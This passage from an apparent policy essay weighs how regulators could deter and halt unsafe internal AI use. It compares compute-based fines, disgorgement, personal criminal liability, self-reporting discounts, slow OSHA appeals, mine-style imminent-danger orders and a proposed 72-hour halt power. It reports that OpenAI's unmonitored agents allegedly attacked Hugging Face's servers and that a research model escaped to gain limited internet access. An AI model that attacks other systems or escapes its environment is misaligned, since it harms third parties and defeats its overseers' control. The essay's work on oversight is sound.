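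California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would instead have based fines on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For the most serious violations, the maximum was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. Computing cost is a better guide than revenue to the scale of an internal project. But labs could shrink the figure by attributing some of the cost to other models, so an enforcer would need to see their accounts. A legislature could avoid choosing one measure by capping fines at the highest of a fixed sum, a share of revenue and a share of computing cost.

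### Taking back the gain

California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits it made from the alleged violations. This matches the penalty to the gain without anyone having to guess the gain in advance, but it can't deter by itself unless detection is nearly certain. If the imaginary lab is caught one time in five and surrenders its $50 million only then, it still keeps $40 million on average. To make the violation unprofitable, it would have to pay a further $200 million when caught, which brings the total to the same $250 million.

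The profit is also hard to measure when the lab has sold nothing. Its gain might be a three-week lead over a competitor, or a model that its agents helped improve while unmonitored. A court could take away that kind of gain directly. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app maker, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper permission. A court could similarly make a lab discard whatever a badly monitored agent had contributed to and return to an earlier version of its model. Engineers would take that more seriously than a fine, and it might also remove something the agent had corrupted. But it could cost the lab far more than the violation was worth, so a court should order it only when it can identify what the agent changed.

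Court orders can also require a lab to restore its monitoring or pay for an outside auditor, which no fine does, but an order is worth little without a penalty for disobeying it. Anyone who intentionally disobeys an order under the Unfair Competition Law can be fined up to $6,000 a day. That is at most about $2.2 million a year, and a lab could choose to pay it and keep disobeying. But a judge can add larger sanctions for contempt, and executives tend to obey judges whatever the penalty, so the low fine is less of a weakness than it appears.

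### Making it personal

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who skipped the safeguard may already have collected a bonus for meeting the deadline. Criminal liability falls on the manager personally, and the company can't serve the sentence for them.

California has expanded its criminal law on willful workplace safety violations. Assembly Bill 2321, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Expands Cal/OSHA Investigation and Enforcement Authority* (2026). State law already made it a crime for employers, and people who direct or manage work, to commit a willful safety violation that caused death or lasting impairment. The new law extends the crime to violations that cause serious injury, illness or exposure. Offenders can face up to a year in county jail or up to three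 years in state prison, and companies can be fined up to $1.5 million.

The law also changes how cases reach a prosecutor. When Cal/OSHA cites a willful violation that seriously hurt or exposed someone, its Bureau of Investigations must investigate. The bureau must then refer the results for prosecution unless it finds too little evidence of a crime, and must record its reasons if it declines. Federal OSHA's 144 prosecutions suggest that creating a criminal offense achieves little if no one has to consider prosecuting it. A law on AI labs would benefit from the same duty to investigate and refer cases. AB 2321 won't help with AI labs, because it punishes violations of workplace safety rules, and a lab's agents mostly endanger other people's computers.

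The best-known American example of personal liability comes from mining. After the Upper Big Branch explosion killed 29 people, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the company that owned the mine, of conspiring to violate safety standards. He served a year in prison. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he had caused the deaths, which would have been much harder. An AI law could likewise punish a willful breach of a clear duty, such as knowingly switching off required monitoring, before anyone is harmed.

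If individuals can be held personally liable, a company might arrange its paperwork so that a junior safety engineer signs everything, and good people would then refuse the job. Since 2002, chief executives of American public companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Having a lab's chief executive sign the risk summaries that go to California would likewise put the liability on someone with the power to fix the problem. The liability should cover only deliberate lies and known violations, because an executive who could go to prison for an honest misjudgment about a new technology would stop writing judgments down.

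### Would heavy fines make labs hide things?

The most serious objection to a $250 million fine is that a lab would work hard to avoid it, and hiding the evidence might be the cheapest way. Suppose a legislature doubled the fine to $500 million and the lab responded by keeping fewer logs, which cut the chance of detection from one in five to one in ten. The expected fine would still be $50 million, and the government would know less than before. Employers have left injuries out of their logs to avoid much smaller consequences, and the managers at Upper Big Branch kept hazards out of the official book.

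The penalty should be much lower for a violation that a lab reports itself. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the general case in a 1994 article on self-reporting. In the example, the fine for a hidden violation could be $400 million, while a lab that came forward before any investigation began could give up its $50 million gain and pay another $10 million. A lab that found a violation in its own records would then choose between paying $60 million for certain and a one-in-five chance of paying $400 million, which has an expected cost of $80 million. Reporting would cost less on average, and the lab would still be $10 million worse off than if it had not committed the violation.

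This works only while the lab believes it is likely enough to be caught. If it put the chance at one in ten, hiding the violation would cost an expected $40 million, and it would keep quiet. The discount also has to be in the law or a published policy, because a lab that reports a violation and hopes for leniency is taking a large risk. SB 53 ties the penalty to severity but doesn't guarantee a lower one for a company that reports its own violation.

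Hiding a violation should also carry a heavier penalty than committing it. The security chief at Upper Big Branch got three years in prison for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents, three times Blankenship's sentence. AB 2321 makes it a crime to willfully interfere with a Cal/OSHA inspection, with up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $5,000. A manager would worry about the jail term, but a $5,000 fine would not deter a company from keeping an inspector away from its logs.

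## How quickly can an enforcer stop a danger?

A fine may change what a company does next time, but OSHA's ordinary procedure is too slow to stop an AI agent that is breaking into other people's servers today. As Amazon's case showed, a citation can take six months to arrive, and a good-faith contest can postpone the duty to fix the hazard for nearly two years more. Federal mine inspectors can order people out of danger on the spot, but no official in the United States has a comparable statutory power over how a lab uses AI internally.

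### How long a contest lasts

Few OSHA inspections lead to a contest. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) received 1,615 new cases in fiscal 2025, about one for every 19 federal inspections. According to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026), its judges closed 1,753 cases that year and held a hearing in only 23 of them. They closed every simple case within a year, 96 percent of ordinary cases within 17 months, and 91 percent of complex cases within 20 months.

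The average case takes less time than those limits suggest. The judges had about 1,340 cases open at any one time and closed them at a rate that implies roughly nine months per case. A case against a frontier lab would probably take longer. When proposed penalties reach $205,000, the commission sends the case to compulsory settlement talks, and it closed 90 percent of those cases within 19 months.

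The news site Investigate Midwest analyzed hundreds of cases and found longer delays, Sentient Media reported. By its count, the judges' part of the process had grown from less than 18 months in 2015 to more than two years, although the number of cases before them had fallen by more than half. Both sets of figures may be right if the analysis mostly covered cases that the parties fought to a decision, which are also the cases in which an employer gains most from delay.

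### One commissioner can be worse than none

Appeals of the judges' decisions go to OSHRC's commissioners. The commission has three seats and needs two votes to decide a case, but no more than one seat has been filled since April 2023. All three were empty from April to October 2025, and Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reported that cases were piling up.

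The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare to one of the commission's seats in October 2025. National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) explains that his confirmation didn't restore the commission's power to decide cases. It may have lengthened some delays. When there are no commissioners, a judge's ruling becomes final after 30 days, and the loser can go to a federal appeals court. A lone commissioner can take up the case, which stops the ruling from becoming final, but can't decide it.

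OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* lists 36 pending appeals, the oldest from October 2021. Judging by the dates, a lone commissioner took up 21 of them. One of the older appeals involves Joon, an Alabama car parts maker that OSHA cited after a robot crushed a 20-year-old worker in June 2016. Ten years after the death, the case still had no final order, though many employers fix a hazard while they contest the citation. The commission closed none of the 36 appeals in July, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026*.

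President Trump has nominated Michael Doyle to a second seat on the commission. The Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* list shows that he was waiting for a full Senate vote as of November 18, 2026. If the Senate doesn't vote before the session ends in early January, the nomination will normally lapse. Doyle's arrival would give the commission a quorum, but he and Snare would have to agree on every decision. Snare isn't taking part in two of the pending cases, so those would still have to wait for a third commissioner. Even with a quorum, OSHRC expects to receive 11 cases and resolve 12 in fiscal 2027, which would shorten the queue by one.

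Some states don't let a contest postpone repairs this way. Since 2011, employers in Washington State have had to fix serious hazards during an appeal unless they get a stay. In California, an employer that loses before a judge generally has to fix a serious hazard while it asks the appeals board to reconsider. Either rule would make more sense for AI than the federal one, because a lab with good lawyers could otherwise keep using a badly monitored agent until it replaced the agent anyway.

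### Imminent danger

The OSH Act has a faster procedure for imminent dangers, those that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt someone before ordinary enforcement could remove them. The inspector first asks the employer to remove the danger or move people away from it. If the employer refuses, the inspector warns the workers and posts a notice, but can't shut down a machine or make anyone leave. Labor Department lawyers have to ask a federal judge to order either.

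The judge protects the employer against an inspector's mistake. In an emergency the judge can issue an order without hearing from the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days. Workers can sue if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to go to court. In 1970 the Senate passed a bill that would have let Labor Department officials temporarily close part of a plant. Opponents thought this gave officials too much power, and Congress left this power out of the final Act.

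A federal mine inspector can order people out of a dangerous area without a judge's approval. When the inspector finds an imminent danger, the Mine Act requires the inspector to issue a written order immediately, removing everyone from the affected area except the people needed to fix it. Inspectors can also order people out when a mine operator misses the deadline for correcting an ordinary violation, and contesting the violation doesn't suspend the deadline.

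The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission reviews an imminent danger order only after the miners have left. The operator has 30 days to challenge the order, and the commission must expedite the case. The order can cover only the dangerous area, and it ends when the danger does. But the operator must pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift, even if the order is later found to be wrong.

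The mine commission may soon lack a quorum, as OSHRC does. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired one of the mine commission's members and dozens of its staff, and Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the commission would lose its quorum in August, when two other terms ended. A podcast released on August 28, Fisher Phillips' *No Quorum, No Problem?* (2026), still said the loss could happen soon. Under the OSH Act, a missing quorum hurts workers because a hazard can remain while an appeal waits, whereas in mining it hurts operators because a mistaken order can stay in force.

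California's system is between the two. A Cal/OSHA inspector who finds an imminent hazard can immediately prohibit the use of a machine or an area, and the employer can demand a hearing within 24 hours. Other Cal/OSHA officials hold the hearing, so the review is less independent than a court's, but it doesn't depend on the Senate confirming anyone.

### Seven years to write a standard

A dispute over a hazard takes longer when no specific rule covers it, and OSHA writes rules slowly. In a 2012 study, the Government Accountability Office found that 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years each on average, and the slowest took 19. The GAO attributed this to growing procedural requirements, changing priorities within OSHA, and the strong evidence that courts expect before they uphold a standard.

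OSHA's work on a heat standard hasn't been much quicker. A federal research institute first recommended one in 1972. OSHA began the current effort in October 2021, proposed a rule in August 2024 and held hearings in the summer of 2025, but doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Federal OSHA still has no heat standard to protect roofers like the one who died in Ohio in 2012.

OSHA can skip most of this process when workers face a grave danger from something toxic or new, and issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once. It then has six months to replace that standard with a permanent one. OSHA has rarely used this power, and courts have often blocked its emergency standards. In November 2021 it told large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later. The Court objected to how much OSHA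 claimed it could regulate, so an AI agency with a clearer statute might do better.

### A doubling every 3.6 months

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The table shows how much that length would grow during some of the delays in workplace and AI enforcement if the trend continued.

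| Delay | Time | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face to California's lawsuit | About 4 months | 2 times |
| Deadline for OSHA to issue a citation | 6 months | 3 times |
| Time in which OSHRC's judges close 96 percent of ordinary cases | 17 months | 26 times |
| Average age of OSHRC's pending appeals in fiscal 2025 | 26 months | 150 times |

The last figure is too large to take seriously as a forecast, since few trends continue at that pace for more than two years. But even if progress slowed to half its current speed, task length would grow fivefold in 17 months. Longer tasks give an agent more time to get into trouble between human checks, though they aren't necessarily more dangerous. A monitoring system that was adequate when a case began could be much too weak by the time a judge ruled.

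California acted quickly by the standards of state lawsuits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the state served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on November 16, but there was still no order to test models more safely.

### Who could have made OpenAI pause?

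OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. OpenAI made the decision itself, and no state or federal AI law would have let an official directly order the pause.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to do anything, though the attorney general can sue for penalties after a violation. The act defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report what happened.

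The attorney general could have asked a judge for a temporary restraining order under the laws the state later sued under. In an emergency, California judges can issue one within a day or so. But his office would have needed evidence of an urgent danger on OpenAI's computers, and it did not serve its subpoena until the pause was almost over.

New York's RAISE Act hadn't taken effect, and it also relies on reports and penalties. The legislature's first version would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act has no such ban.

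The European Commission has more power on paper. It can evaluate a general-purpose model and, if it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the model withdrawn from the European market. These powers are poorly suited to a case like OpenAI's pause, because they work best on models already on the market, and the evaluation alone could have taken longer than eleven days. It is also unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that stays inside a lab.

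In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more direct power in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Senior federal officials named in the law could temporarily halt a model's development, internal use or release, or order specific precautions, when existing standards couldn't deal with a danger in time. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.

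ARI's proposal would therefore have covered OpenAI's training and testing, but officials might not have had the evidence to use it. Limited internet access could be the start of another Hugging Face attack or a configuration mistake that nobody exploited. If officials had issued an order on September 20, they would have had until September 23 to go to court with whatever they had learned.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have to stop them (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI wants the government to test each frontier model before release, but without the power to block it, and the company could release the model if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. A test before release would come too late to stop an agent that escapes during training,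 as OpenAI's did in July.

### The case for a power to halt

An agent can do serious damage in the time it takes to write a legal brief. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a lab can start hundreds more within minutes. Fines and lawsuits can compensate victims afterwards if the damage is limited, but frontier AI laws exist mainly because the damage might not be limited.

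Halting a model is also easier to reverse than most industrial shutdowns. Restarting a refinery can be dangerous, as it was at BP's Texas City plant. A lab saves copies of a model throughout training and can usually resume from the latest one. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so obeying such an order from an official would be technically simple, at least for the jobs its system controls.

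OpenAI's pause shows that a lab can survive an eleven-day halt, but not that labs will stop without an order. OpenAI was under investigation at the time and had plenty of reason to look careful. A lab that was a few weeks from overtaking its competitors, with nobody watching, might carry on and fix the problem later, knowing that its competitors could keep training if it stopped. If several labs had the same fault, a regulator could stop all of them, so none would fall behind the others by being careful.

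### What a mistake would cost

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, or about $27 million a day. A 72-hour order that idled all of that computing would waste about $82 million. Suppose the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in damage, the figure SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. The halt would be worth its cost if it had more than about a one-in-twelve chance of preventing the damage. For a $10 billion disaster, a chance of about one in 120 would be enough.

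The numbers are invented, and they leave out deaths and the lead the lab would lose to its competitors, which could be worth more than the computing. Still, based on these numbers, officials would probably be right to issue many orders that later looked unnecessary. A lab that had received three such orders in a year would find this hard to accept, and a judge might too.

A narrow order could be much less disruptive. A mine inspector clears the dangerous section and may leave the rest of the mine working. An AI inspector could disconnect one group of agents from the internet, or take away their permission to change code, while other training continued. A complete halt could be dangerous if it switched off the systems that monitor agents or repair security flaws. An inspector who didn't know how the lab's systems depended on each other could make that mistake.

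Inspectors would also have trouble recognizing an imminent danger. In an underground coal mine they can measure the methane, and federal rules require the operator to take people out of the area when it reaches 1.5 percent. AI has no such measurement. ARI wants each lab to write its own stopping conditions into its safety framework. The best would be facts an inspector could check, such as whether an agent had reached a network outside its test environment. A condition such as "the model is dangerously autonomous" would fail to bring about a halt because people would argue over whether it had been met.

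ARI would also halt development or deployment when a lab and its regulator disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, until they settled the dispute. This reverses the OSH Act's rule on contests. It would protect the public better, but an examiner with a weak objection could stop a lab for as long as the dispute lasted, so such disputes would need their own deadline.

Officials might also abuse the power. A president could threaten to shut down a lab whose executives had criticized the administration, and even a 72-hour halt could ruin a product launch. ARI argues that similar discretion already exists, because the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. A law that named the officials, required evidence and made them go to court within three days would improve on that, but only if the White House also stopped applying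 informal pressure.

A halt power could make labs more secretive. An engineer who discovered an escape would know that reporting it might stop the whole company's work, and managers might want a few more days to be sure. ARI would protect companies from being penalized solely for truthful disclosures. A halt isn't legally a penalty, but a lab that would lose $27 million a day may be just as reluctant to risk one. A regulator could promise to use the narrowest effective order when a lab reports a danger promptly and has already contained it.

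Officials can't stop a danger that nobody has noticed, and OpenAI allegedly hadn't noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. ARI's plan would require government examiners to report imminent dangers immediately, but they would first need to see the same logs as the company and understand them.

### Review in days

A power to act first and justify it later is fair only if the review is quick. A mine operator has 30 days to apply for review, which would be far too long for a lab to wait, although an operator in a hurry can apply at once. Cal/OSHA's 24-hour hearing is fast enough, but the agency's officials might be reluctant to overrule a colleague. ARI's use of the courts makes the review more independent and avoids relying on a small commission that may lack a quorum.

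Federal judges can rule within days when they have to, but few could tell from a set of logs whether an agent had escaped. The judge could appoint an independent technical expert, and a court could keep a list of experts with security clearances and no financial ties to any lab, so that nobody had to search for one during the 72 hours. The lab should have to provide its records as soon as the order arrived. Otherwise it could withhold them until the 72 hours ran out and then complain that the government had no evidence.

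A late court ruling also creates a risk, whether the order lapses or continues. ARI's order would lapse, which gives the government a strong reason to prepare its case but could let a dangerous system restart because a judge was busy. If the order continued instead, a mistaken halt could last for months, as OSHRC's appeals do. The law could allow one short extension if the judge's expert confirmed a real danger but needed more time to measure it.
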